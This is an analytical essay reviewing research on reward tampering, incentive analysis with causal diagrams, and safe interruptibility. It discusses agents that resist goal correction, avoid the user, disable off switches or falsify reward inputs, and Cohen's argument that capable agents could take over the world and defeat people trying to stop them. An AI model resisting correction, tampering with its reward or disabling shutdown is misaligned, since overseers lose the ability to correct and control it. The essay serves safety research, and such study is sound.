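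One of the interviewers suggests that the designers could show the agent that paper doesn't count. Cohen imagines them pressing a button to mark such rewards as wrong. The agent could then conclude that its reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button, which would again fit all the evidence.

Ring and Orseau assumed that their agent explores enough to become confident that the delusion box exists. Cohen and colleagues give a reason why an agent would explore. If it expects to collect rewards for a long time, it can gain a great deal from finding out which hypothesis is true.

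Cohen's essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* goes through the six assumptions behind this prediction and considers when each might fail:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them. Cohen has himself designed a "pessimistic" agent that doesn't satisfy this assumption.
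3. It has no strong initial bias against the proximal model. An agent that has only ever played chess probably does have one, because "winning brings reward" is a much simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on Earth that simulates chess games.
4. Experiments that distinguish the two models are cheap. They may not be for an agent that cares only about the near future.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out some achievement, an agent with a wide enough range of actions can probably manage it. Sealing the agent and its human operator in a box together might provide such an argument.
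6. The agent can beat weaker opponents when winning is possible. Here the opponents are the people who would try to stop it.

Cohen considers agents capable of taking over the world, run by people who aren't trying to avoid the problem. Using figures he describes as deliberately optimistic, he estimates a 10 per cent chance that every such agent would violate at least one assumption.

A diagram of the magic box has a path from the agent's action through the camera image to its reward. The path is the same whether the agent plans for the next five rewards or the next million years, but Cohen expects only the far-sighted agent to make the effort to experiment. His prediction therefore depends on assumptions that are not in the diagram.

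The six assumptions also make his prediction easier to refute than anything one can read from a path in the diagram. A capable agent that satisfied all six and left the camera alone would be evidence against it. In practice, a defender could blame almost any failed prediction on one of the assumptions, and nobody can run the full experiment with an agent that could take over the world. Parts of the argument are easier to test, such as whether a less powerful agent would try the sheet of paper.

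### When the diagram is wrong

The theorem guarantees its conclusion only for the diagram as drawn. Suppose the designers lock the reward program and remove the arrow from the agent's action to the reward function in the diagram. If the agent can persuade a technician to unlock the program, its action can still affect the reward function through a path the diagram omits. The designers would conclude that the agent has no incentive to tamper when it may well have one.

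A useful diagram has to leave some arrows out, and each omission is a factual claim that could be false. Drawing every arrow that might exist would guard against false omissions, but each extra arrow can only add paths, and with enough of them the test would rule out nothing.

*Agent Incentives* acknowledges that the analysis requires knowing the causal relationships in advance. It argues that this is less of a problem than it sounds, since many of them follow from how the designers build the agent and its objective. This argument is more convincing for a program's internal workings than for the people and machines around it. The paper also notes that causal relationships that change over time are hard to represent in a diagram, and that diagrams don't show which of two incentives is stronger.

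People can also disagree about whose view of the world the diagram should represent. Everitt and colleagues draw the causal relationships in the environment and the limits on what the agent knows. Their analysis therefore identifies real ways to get reward, which will matter mainly for systems capable of using them. Cohen objects that an agent that plans with a model of the world and already knows its reward function doesn't need to model that function as something it could change. He calls reward function tampering a "phantom" problem for such agents. A diagram of the environment would include an arrow from the action to the reward function, but the agent's model would not, so the agent wouldn't act on that influence.

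An experiment can't refute the theorem itself. If an agent tampers after the designers have supposedly removed the path, either the designers left an arrow out of the diagram or the agent wasn't choosing the best action for its utility. A defender of the theorem can always find a missing arrow afterwards, so the experimenter has to publish the diagram and define tampering before running the test.

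### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Incentives are defined in terms of optimal policies, but a trained system follows whatever policy its training produced, which may not be optimal. Carey, Langlois and colleagues say that incentives predict behaviour only imperfectly, and only for an agent "smart enough" to do what helps it reach its goals. Everitt and colleagues say their paper covers only outer alignment, which concerns whether the training process aims at the right thing. They leave aside inner alignment, which concerns whether the trained system pursues that aim.

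In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that reward, in the usual methods of deep reinforcement learning, is a signal that changes the agent, and that the agent doesn't necessarily want it. When a reward arrives, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led to the preceding actions.

Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens computations such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". The robot may later learn that it could also get reward by pressing the button. But it may still not press it, because training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about reward. If it never presses the button, training never strengthens the habit of pressing it. Similarly, someone may know that a drug would feel wonderful and still not want to take it.

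Turner mainly had in mind methods that adjust behaviour directly after each reward, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. He didn't rule out agents that care about reward.

Cohen replied that some tasks can't be done well without deliberately pursuing reward. For example, to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, playing each one 50 times, an agent has to use the early rounds to find out what earns reward and the later rounds to earn it. Cohen argued that an agent that had learned this strategy would consider it elsewhere too, and find that it works there.

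This is a good argument that capable agents will learn what causes reward, but it is less convincing about what they will do with that knowledge. A player can study how a game awards points, try hard for a high score, and still refuse to edit the score file because that wouldn't count as winning. This player and a pure reward maximiser behave alike until they have a chance to cheat, so success at the game can't show which of the two training has produced.

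Cohen also thinks Turner's side infers too much from the fact that people don't devote their lives to stimulating their own reward systems. He argues this would matter only if people learned all their goals through reinforcement, and many human desires are innate. Turner's account of the brain does include reward circuits that the genome hard-codes, so Cohen overstates the disagreement. But he is right that the human case is weak evidence about a machine that learns all its goals through training.

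Another reply accepts Turner's account of training but disputes what training would strengthen. *Reward button alignment* argues that the learning process will easily latch onto the button press, because it is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward. On this view, the robot could come to want the button pressed for the same reason that Turner expects it to care about rubbish. This is more likely if the robot often sees the button and hears it click during training than if the reward arrives invisibly.

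Planning doesn't guarantee that an agent will tamper with its reward either. *Reward Function Design* points out that in actor-critic systems, which learn to estimate the value of situations as well as how to act, the agent generally judges complex plans by its learned estimate, not by the true reward function. Training brings the two closer together, but they diverge in unfamiliar situations. A new tampering scheme is unfamiliar, so the agent might give it a low value even though it would earn the maximum reward.

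Textbook proofs show that learning can converge on a policy that maximises reward, but they require the learner to keep improving its choices in every state. A realistic agent visits only some states and may never try the action that would have taught it to tamper. Some standard algorithms don't maximise reward even in theory.

Turner's objection weakens predictions that tampering will happen, including Cohen's, but it also affects the diagram's ability to rule tampering out. His essay quotes Quintin Pope's remark that an AI would probably want control of the reward button anyway, to stop people from changing its values in ways it wouldn't endorse. Suppose the designers have removed every path from the robot's actions through the button to its reward. If the robot has come to care about tidy floors, the utility node should represent tidy floors. There may then be a path from seizing the button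 to tidier floors, because seizing it would keep the robot's future behaviour unchanged. The designers' fix would suit an agent that wants reward, which this robot doesn't. Cohen allows for a similar failure when he says that an agent with no incentive to seek power might still seek it because training had produced a flawed policy.

None of this favours the older arguments. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent and the hedonistic agent of 2016 are maximisers by definition. If training doesn't produce agents like these, the conclusions about them don't apply to trained systems. Omohundro's argument is less vulnerable to this problem, since an agent could protect its goals whatever they were. Pope's remark is a version of that argument.

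An experimenter can avoid the problem by programming an agent to calculate and maximize expected reward, but the result would show little about systems that acquire their aims through training. With a trained system, the experimenter first needs evidence that it pursues reward. Otherwise, if it leaves the tile alone, that could be because the designers cut the path or because it never pursued reward.

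## The reward tampering claims set beside their predecessors

The March 2021 revision of the 2019 reward tampering paper makes nine numbered claims. The first five concern the reward function and the feedback that trains it, and the last four concern the reward function's inputs. Most are about instrumental goals, which an agent would pursue because they lead to more reward.

Some of the claims are more testable than others. Under Claims 1, 6 and 8, an agent "may" have a certain goal. No experiment could refute this, because a path in a diagram is compatible with the agent tampering or not tampering. Claim 7 is only that a certain kind of reward function exists. Claims 2 to 5 and Claim 9 rule goals out, so an experimenter could hope to find an agent that contradicts them.

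### Judging the future by the present reward function

According to Claim 1, a standard reinforcement-learning agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention one exception, an agent that has nothing to gain from tampering because its reward function already gives every state the maximum reward.

Claim 1 is weaker than its predecessor. In 2016, Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that replacing its own utility function is optimal for their hedonistic agent. They also said that this incentive arises in agents built to maximise reward at every step, as in reinforcement learning. Claim 1 covers more situations, including those where the agent would gain too little from tampering to make it worthwhile, but implies less about each.

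The remedy is current-reward-function optimisation. Let k be the present step and m the last step of the run. A standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ)

A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of this sum instead:

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ)

The only difference is that the present reward function, Θₖ, scores every future state. The agent can't tamper with Θₖ because it is already in place when the agent acts.

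Suppose the grid contains one diamond and two rocks, and the current reward function wrongly gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. The agent could change the diamond's value to +1 and push all three objects into the goal area. A standard agent scores this plan at 1 + 2 = 3 per step and pushing in only the rocks at 2, so it prefers to tamper. A current-reward-function agent still counts the diamond as −1, so it scores the tampering plan at 2 − 1 = 1 and prefers to push in only the rocks. It has no reason to rewrite the diamond's value, but it still collects the wrong objects.

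### Planning for a later change of goal

The user may correct the reward function during the run. An agent that always follows its current reward function might then move rocks into the goal area and later remove them to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this reversal time-inconsistent (TI) and describe two ways for an agent to plan for it.

A TI-considering agent expects its later self to follow whatever reward function it has by then. It therefore plans backwards from the last step, working out what it would do at each step under each possible reward function. An agent that now wants rocks foresees that a later self that wanted diamonds would undo its work, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Claim 2 is that, under three assumptions, the only instrumental goal such an agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. "Preserving" allows some changes, as long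 as anything that is best by the new function is also best by the old one.

Claim 2 is Omohundro's argument for goal preservation, and its agent is the realistic agent of 2016 under a new name, as Everitt and colleagues say in a footnote. The 2016 theorem that realistic agents make only essentially harmless modifications already contains most of the claim. The later paper adds the user, whereas in the 2016 model only the agent could change its utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues had still warned in 2016 that the agent would resist correction by its designers.

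A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it would choose all its later actions by its present reward function, even though it won't, so changing that function doesn't affect how it scores a plan. According to Claim 3, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, given two of the three assumptions. It is also simpler to build, because it doesn't have to predict its later reward functions.

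Everitt and colleagues credit this idea to Orseau and Armstrong, who had used it to make agents safe to interrupt. The ignorant agent that Everitt, Filan and colleagues described in 2016 is an even closer match, because it plans in the same way and is just as indifferent to changes in its utility function. They treated this indifference as a fault, since the agent might damage itself by accident. In the later paper it is mainly an advantage, since an agent indifferent to changes in its reward function will let people correct it. The two papers use much the same mathematics but address different dangers.

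The TI-ignoring agent also has a weakness, because it tolerates correction but does nothing to make correction effective. Suppose the user is about to change the reward function so that it no longer rewards diamonds, and the agent can start a diamond-making process that nobody will be able to stop. The agent will start the process anyway, because its current reward function still rewards diamonds.

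Everitt and colleagues also suggest that some familiar learning algorithms may already behave in one of these two ways. If so, researchers could test the distinction on agents not designed to illustrate it.

### Four agents in the same grid

Besides the tiles that flip the values of rocks and diamonds, the grid has a tile for the user. When the agent steps on it, both values are set as the user intends. The agent starts with a reward function that favours rocks. It starts next to a wall and directly above the user, so the shortest way to the diamond and the two rocks crosses the user's tile, but the agent can take a detour around it.

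Everitt and colleagues describe what the best policy would be for each type of agent. The table also includes a direct learner, which treats the user's corrections as evidence about what the user wants. The rewards are per step once the objects are in place, assuming the goal area has room for all three.

| Agent | What it does | Goal area | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
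| Standard | Makes both values +1 and gathers everything | 1 diamond, 2 rocks | 3 | −1 |
| TI-considering | Avoids the user and the value tiles, and gathers rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| TI-ignoring | Crosses the user's tile on its way, and gathers the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Direct learner | Goes to the user to learn the task, and gathers the diamond | 1 diamond | 1 | 1 |

The direct learner has no separate reward function for anyone to tamper with, so its observed reward here is the reward the corrected function would give.

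By the user's standard, the TI-considering agent does worse than the standard agent, which rewrites its reward function but still brings in the diamond. The TI-considering agent protects the designers' mistake. It also avoids the user, which violates one of the conditions the designers rely on. By the paper's own conditions, current-reward-function optimisation has stopped the agent from rewriting the values but not from interfering with their correction. If the initial function had been right, both kinds of current-reward-function agent would have gathered the diamond, for an observed and an intended reward of 1.

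The TI-ignoring agent succeeds partly because of where the user stands. If the user were in a far corner, this agent would have no reason to go there and would gather the two rocks, for an observed reward of 2 and an intended reward of −2. The direct learner would go to the user if it expected the information to be worth the time. Moving the user would therefore distinguish two agents that look equally well behaved in the original grid.

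These are conclusions about ideal agents. Everitt and colleagues leave it to later work to check that trained agents behave this way.

### Private, uninformative and state-based

The three assumptions each correspond to arrows that must be missing from the diagram.

The reward function is private if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions, which is not the case if others can read it. An agent might then rewrite its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, just as a negotiator might sign a binding contract to show good faith. It would have this reason to change the function even though it judges the result by the old one.

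The reward function is uninformative if seeing it doesn't help the agent predict what will happen in the world. If the user responds to changes in the reward function in ways that reveal something useful, it is informative, and a TI-considering agent might alter it to see how the user reacts. A TI-ignoring agent has no such reason, because it plans as if its later selves won't see their reward functions, so Claim 3 doesn't need to assume that the reward function is uninformative.

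The reward function is state-based if the reward for a future step depends only on the state of the world at that step, not on which reward function the agent has by then. If the present function rewarded the agent for having a different function tomorrow, even a current-reward-function agent would have an incentive to switch. A reward function that is not state-based can also make an agent safer. Everitt, Filan and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that designers could prevent dangerous self-modification by making the utility function penalize all self-modification, but they preferred not to do this because it would also discourage useful changes, such as making the agent's code faster.

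Everitt and colleagues write that these assumptions would be "easy to miss without careful causal modeling". If so, that is a good argument for the diagrams, since each assumption points to a way a supposedly safe agent could fail. But they also say, in a footnote to the same paper, that the 2016 paper had stated all three together under the name "modification independence".

The 2016 condition has two parts. First, the agent's utility must depend only on its ordinary actions and observations, not on any changes it has made to itself. This is the state-based assumption in different notation. Second, the agent's predictions about what it will observe next must not depend on those changes either. This rules out a reward function that affects the world directly, so the condition includes privacy. Everitt and Hutter co-wrote both the 2016 paper and the 2019 paper, and the 2016 paper contains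 no causal diagrams, so they can't have needed a diagram to notice that some such condition was necessary.

However, Everitt, Filan and colleagues don't seem to have seen the importance of the assumption about predictions. They called it "mainly a technical assumption", justified it in a sentence about the integrity of the agent's internals, and gave no example of an agent that would misbehave without it. The later paper splits the condition into parts that a designer can check one at a time, describes how an agent could exploit two of them, and identifies which kind of agent can do without one.

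The match between the papers is also looser than the footnote suggests. In the 2016 paper, only the agent could modify its utility function, so it could hardly learn anything from a modification. The uninformativeness assumption matters once a user can change the function too. A conditional probability also doesn't distinguish a reward function that causes an event from one that is only evidence of it, whereas a causal diagram shows the two with different arrows. The diagrams helped to explain an existing assumption.

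### Learning what the user wants

The remedies so far leave the agent either resisting the user's corrections or failing to plan for them. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that learn the intended reward function in a way they can't steer. Armstrong and colleagues called such a learning process uninfluenceable in 2020. For a learner that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, the condition is that for every policy π and every candidate reward function θ,

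E[P(Θ′ = θ | data) | π] = P(Θ′ = θ)

The right-hand side is the agent's current probability that θ is the intended function. The left-hand side is the probability it expects to give θ later, averaged over the data it might see. The agent can act to become more certain, but it can't expect to push its beliefs in a direction it chooses.

The August 2019 version of the paper gives a numerical example of the problem. An expert has truthfully told the agent that the user wants diamonds, and the agent has two actions left. Each attempt to find a diamond succeeds 25 per cent of the time, while collecting a rock always works. The agent can also consult a fool, who always says "rock". The agent receives a reward of 1 when it collects the item named in the latest feedback.

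Looking for diamonds twice has an expected reward of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. Asking the fool and then collecting a rock guarantees a reward of 1, so a standard agent asks the fool. A TI-ignoring agent judges the rock by the feedback it already has and values that plan at 0. A direct learner also values it at 0, provided it knows the fool gives the same answer whatever the user wants.

Claim 4 is that a direct learner's only instrumental goal for the user's feedback is to make it more informative about the intended reward function. This requires versions of the same three assumptions, with the feedback in place of the reward function. The learner's design comes from 2016 work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent infers a person's goals from the person's actions. Dewey's agent, which weighs a pool of possible utility functions,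 is an older, related design. The limit on the agent's remaining goals is new, but it still allows some unpleasant behaviour, such as interrogating the user by force to get better information.

The direct learner also depends heavily on what its designers tell it about the feedback. It never observes the intended reward function, so it can't learn from experience how feedback relates to that function. If the designers wrongly tell it that the fool is reliable, the learner won't correct the mistake.

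Claim 5 covers an agent that avoids this problem by pursuing the reward function that would have resulted if some fixed, harmless policy had chosen its actions. In the grid, the harmless policy walks to the user and stays there. The agent predicts that the user would then have set the values to reward diamonds, so it gathers the diamond. Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke had proposed this kind of agent in 2017. Claim 5 again adds a limit on the agent's goals, stating that its only instrumental goal for the actual reward function is to make that function a better guide to the hypothetical one. However, the agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

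Armstrong compared his account of reward learning with Everitt and Hutter's by drawing both as causal graphs. His learning process takes the agent's history of actions and observations and gives a probability for each possible reward function. Everitt and Hutter divide the observations into states, which earn reward, and data, which indicate what to reward. Armstrong found that the two accounts match, at least informally. Their rule for inferring a reward function from data corresponds to his learning process, and their environment and intended reward function together correspond to his environment. In the uninfluenceable case, the formalisms differ only in how they divide the same information between the environment and whatever determines the right reward function. If the translation holds, describing an agent in one formalism rather than the other gives an experimenter no reason to expect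 different behaviour.

### False inputs and the agent's own beliefs

According to Claim 6, a standard agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the inputs to its reward function. This restates Ring and Orseau's conclusion about the delusion box but omits their calculation of when the agent would use the box.

The discussion of the claim adds a more specific idea, that an agent has a stronger net incentive to tamper if it and its reward function have separate cameras. Covering a shared lens would also blind the agent, which gives it a reason not to, whereas with separate cameras it can corrupt the reward function's input and still see where it is going. An experimenter could test this by comparing two agents that differ only in whether they share a camera with their reward function. But Ring and Orseau had already drawn much the same contrast, between agents that must falsify everything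 they see and one that can overwrite its reward alone.

The remedy in Claim 7 is sound in theory but nearly useless in practice. A history-based reward function takes as input everything the agent has done and observed. If some fixed policy reliably performs the task, designers could therefore write a reward function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In a version of the grid where the agent can place false diamonds in its own view, the agent would earn reward only by stepping up, stepping right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues admit that anyone who could write this reward function could usually just program the policy.

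They credit the idea to 2018 work by Jan Leike and colleagues, but it is older. Everitt, Filan and colleagues used the same construction in 2016, noting that any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns value only when the agent's latest action matches that policy. Dewey made a similar point in 2011, saying that any agent could be described as an observation-utility maximiser.

The more promising remedy is Hibbard's, in which the reward depends on what the agent believes about the world. Everitt and colleagues found that the reward function then has to correctly interpret the numbers that store those beliefs. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might store this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). If further training replaces the first model with the second, a reward function that treats the first number as confidence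 in state 1 will reward the opposite of what it rewarded before, although nothing in the world has changed.

An agent that foresees a change to its model may try to keep the present one (Claim 8). It might also accept the new model but rewrite its reward function to match. Under Claim 9, an agent that plans as if its model will never change has no instrumental goal to influence future models. Both claims assume a fixed reward function and a model that is private to the agent.

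These two are the most original of the nine claims. Everitt and colleagues name no predecessor for either, though Omohundro had already expected systems to protect whatever measures their utility, which here includes the model. His argument doesn't obviously suggest that an agent might resist training that makes its model more accurate, because the improvement would garble its goals. An experimenter could look for that behaviour and check whether it disappears when the agent ignores future changes to its model.

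The solution to input tampering in Claim 9 works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent could seek out beliefs that the function misreads. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal whether it is making progress on the task.

The August 2019 version made two stronger claims. It claimed that agents rewarded according to their model of the world had no incentive to tamper with inputs, and that none of the agents it considered had an incentive to tamper with their own beliefs. It argued that an agent chooses its actions based on its present beliefs about the future, so it gains nothing by planning to deceive itself later. Neither of these two claims appears in that form among the nine claims of 2021.

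The earlier version also shows where the diagrams stop being useful for choosing a remedy. Judged by the graph alone, a designer could prevent input tampering the same way as reward function tampering, by having the agent evaluate the future using the current link between the world and its observations. Everitt and colleagues don't recommend this because that link is too complex to write down. A reward function is easy to copy because it is usually a program on a nearby computer, but the graph doesn't show this practical difference between the two problems.

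| Claim | What it says | Closest predecessor | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A standard agent may want to change its reward function | Hedonistic agent (2016) | Restated, in a weaker form |
| 2 | A TI-considering agent can want only to preserve its reward function | Omohundro; realistic agent (2016) | Sharpened |
| 3 | A TI-ignoring agent doesn't want to influence its reward function | Ignorant agent (2016); Orseau and Armstrong | Sharpened |
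| 4 | A direct learner can want only more informative feedback | Hadfield-Menell and colleagues; Dewey | Sharpened |
| 5 | An agent pursuing a hypothetical reward function can want only better information about it | Armstrong and O'Rourke | Sharpened |
| 6 | A standard agent may want to falsify its inputs | Ring and Orseau | Restated |
| 7 | If some policy reliably does the task, some history-based reward function avoids input tampering | Dewey; the 2016 paper; Leike and colleagues | Restated |
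| 8 | A TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may want to preserve its model of the world | Omohundro, in general terms | Mostly new |
| 9 | A TI-ignoring agent with belief-based rewards doesn't want to influence its future models | The argument for Claim 3 | New application |

### The dispute of 2019

When the first version came out, readers in an online discussion made a similar complaint about its originality. One wrote that the paper spent many pages on a fairly simple idea that people had discussed in various forms for at least a decade, though the formal treatment might persuade machine-learning researchers to take AI safety more seriously. The same reader thought it odd to call the remedy surprising, since some researchers had studied decision theory precisely because the agents it describes could keep their goals stable. A co-author replied that the remedy did tend to surprise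 people in reinforcement learning.

Another reader felt that researchers kept re-solving the same problems and worried that this was a sign of an unhealthy field. A third recognised the solution from a post by Abram Demski on what he called the easy problem of wireheading. The authors agreed and said the paper should have mentioned the connection. In Demski's terms, reward function tampering is the easy problem and feedback tampering is the hard one.

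Tom Everitt agreed that remedies for reward function tampering had long existed. He defended the paper by saying it had gathered explanations scattered across many papers and formalisms and had worked out which remedy deals with which kind of tampering. He thought one of its most useful insights was that each problem corresponds to an unwanted path in a causal influence diagram, and that basically all the remedies work by removing that path.

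This is a reasonable defence of the paper as a piece of organisation, but matching remedies to problems was not entirely new either. That matching implies, for example, that an agent with a well-protected reward function might still falsify its inputs. Ring and Orseau had already said this about the Gödel machine, as had Everitt, Filan and colleagues about their own chess player. The idea of removing paths more plausibly produced something new. It treats current-reward-function optimisation as replacing a future variable with its present version, and applying the same replacement to the agent's model of the world led to Claims 8 and 9.

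A decision tree or a game of one or two steps is enough for the rocks and diamonds, where counting three objects shows what each agent will do. One reader argued that such models would capture most of the interesting behaviour, and doubted that the diagrams were needed. But the calculation has to be redone whenever the rewards change. Under Claim 3, a TI-ignoring agent with a private, state-based reward function has no reason to tamper with it, however many rocks there are and whatever they are worth.

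## A tested prediction about interruption and learning algorithms

Everitt and colleagues suggested that some familiar learning algorithms may already ignore later changes to their goals. Researchers have tested a closely related idea: when people sometimes stop or override an agent, whether it learns to resist depends on the equation its learning algorithm solves, not on how capable it is.

Disabling an off switch isn't reward tampering, because it doesn't change the reward process. But the strongest early candidate for a distinctive prediction is about off switches. Anyone who assumes that trained agents maximise reward would expect all of them to disable a switch that reduces their reward.

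### The robot in the rain

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or, for a bigger reward, fetch boxes from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it in. These interruptions lower the average reward for going out, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. A more resourceful robot might learn to disable the shutdown button. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that installing a kill switch is easy, but it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

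Orseau and Armstrong's solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. The button replaces the robot's chosen action with another, such as stopping, and the learning algorithm records the replacement as if the robot had chosen it. They call an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it chooses its actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property but standard Sarsa doesn't.

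### A corridor and a detour

Both algorithms keep a table of estimates. Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after taking action a in state s. After each step, the algorithm moves one estimate a fraction α of the way towards a target:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × target

The target is the reward just received, r, plus a discount factor γ times the value of the next state, s′. The algorithms differ in which action they use to value the next state. Sarsa has two versions, which Langlois and Everitt call empirical and virtual in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021).

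| Algorithm | Target | Next action, a′, that it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | The one the agent carries out, even if a supervisor imposed it |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + γ Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the agent's own policy, even if a supervisor replaces it |

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor, for a reward of 1, or by a detour, for a reward of 0.8. A supervisor stops it on half its trips through the corridor, and it gets no reward for those trips. For simplicity, there is no discounting (γ = 1) and no random exploration once the robot has learned.

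Inside the corridor, the robot can go on or stop. All three algorithms credit the reward to the action the robot carried out, so they all value going on at 1 and stopping at 0. They differ in the value they give to entering the corridor. Q-learning uses the best next action, which is going on, so it values entering at 1. Virtual Sarsa uses the robot's own choice, which is also going on, so its value is also 1. Empirical Sarsa uses what the robot does. The robot goes on half the time and stops half the time, so the value of entering is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

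Q-learning and virtual Sarsa therefore take the corridor, and empirical Sarsa takes the detour. The first two average 0.5 per trip when they could get 0.8, and more training won't change that. An interrupted trip strengthens Q-learning's preference for the corridor. If α is 0.1 and the current estimate for entering the corridor is 0.6, an interrupted trip raises Q-learning's estimate to 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64. The same trip lowers empirical Sarsa's estimate to 0.54.

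If the supervisor stops a fraction p of the trips, empirical Sarsa estimates the corridor's value as 1 − p and switches to the detour once p exceeds 0.2. Q-learning stays in the corridor even when p is 0.9. But if the supervisor stops every trip, the robot never carries out "go on" in the corridor, so it never learns the reward for doing so. Q-learning then also takes the detour if its estimates start at zero.

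This exception matters because the convergence proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which a perfectly reliable supervisor would prevent. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let the button fail sometimes, with a probability that shrinks towards zero. Under one schedule that satisfies their proof, the button fails with probability 1/log t after t steps. After a million steps it still fails about 7 per cent of the time, which is a lot for an emergency stop. Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, objected that the method works only if designers relax this new parameter slowly enough.

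### The off switch and the whisky

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a small game in *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent crosses a warehouse to reach a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. Its route runs through a tile that half the time holds it in place until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables the interruption. Pressing it takes a few extra steps, but an interrupted agent never gets the 50 points, so a reward maximiser presses the button.

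Leike and colleagues expected the result to depend on whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An on-policy algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following. An off-policy algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of the best policy while following a different one, so it should ignore the off switch.

The same indifference should hurt Q-learning in a second game, where the agent is heading for gold worth 50 and can drink a flask of whisky on the way for an extra 5. The whisky makes the agent move at random most of the time, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning estimates the value of drinking as if the agent will make the best moves afterwards, although it will rarely manage to, so the agent should drink the whisky.

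They trained two deep-learning agents, A2C (on-policy) and Rainbow (off-policy), for 1 million steps with 20 random seeds, and discarded the worst quarter of the runs. A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow didn't. A2C isn't suited to the whisky game, so for that game they compared Rainbow with a version that used Sarsa's update. Ordinary Rainbow drank the whisky, and the Sarsa version learned to walk around it.

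The whisky result is the better evidence because the two agents differed only in their update rule. A2C and Rainbow also differ in how they explore and in whether they store and reuse old experience, so any of these differences could have contributed to their different behavior with the button.

The experiment also suggested that the labels "on-policy" and "off-policy" were too coarse. Rainbow ignored the off switch only after a small code change made it learn from the action it had carried out rather than the one it had proposed. In the corridor example, recording the proposed action would attribute the results of interrupted trips to "go on". The value of "go on" would then fall to 0.5, and Q-learning would take the detour.

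Leike and colleagues also ran Rainbow without its multi-step updates, which train the agent on several steps of experience at once. With three-step updates, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, presumably because three steps of real experience include some of the stumbling.

### Four algorithms in the same two games

Langlois and Everitt generalised the problem by adding a rule to the usual Markov decision process. The rule gives the probability of each executed action, given the agent's policy and the current state. It can represent a supervisor's override, a broken motor or the effects of a flask of whisky.

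The experiments compared Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa with an evolution strategy called UH-CMA-ES. An evolution strategy tries variations on a whole policy and favours those that get more reward overall, without evaluating individual steps. In the corridor example, it would take the detour, which yields 0.8, over the direct route, which averages 0.5.

Before its experiments, "How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified" proves that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge to the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions. Empirical Sarsa takes later modifications into account if it converges, but in some environments it cannot converge because its equations have no solution.

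| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The table shows which way each trained policy was most likely to turn at the first point where it had a choice. All runs of a given algorithm ended with the same behaviour. The paper gives conflicting figures for the size of the experiment. The number of training steps is 100 million in the main text but 10 million in the appendix, and the number of runs per algorithm is 10 in the appendix but 15 in the graphs.

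These agents were far simpler than those of 2017. They used no neural networks and stored one estimate for each combination of state and action. Langlois and Everitt also shrank the whisky grid from six by three cells to four by two, and biased the drunken agent's random moves away from the gold so that drinking would still put the agent at a disadvantage.

No algorithm behaved well in both games. The ones that did not interfere with the off switch also drank the whisky, because they ignored both kinds of modification. Designers can avoid this problem by choosing what the algorithm records. If it records the action the drunken agent intended, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This doesn't work for every modification, because a supervisor may base an override on the agent's whole policy, not just its choice in the current state.

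Virtual Sarsa is the important case for the 2017 hypothesis. Langlois and Everitt classify it as on-policy because its update uses an action from the agent's current policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. They conclude that whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy doesn't predict how an agent responds to modifications.

This is right, but the counterexample predates the hypothesis. Orseau and Armstrong described the same algorithm in 2016 as "Safe Sarsa" and proved it was safely interruptible. Leike and colleagues knew of this result and noted that a simple modification can sometimes make an on-policy algorithm safe.

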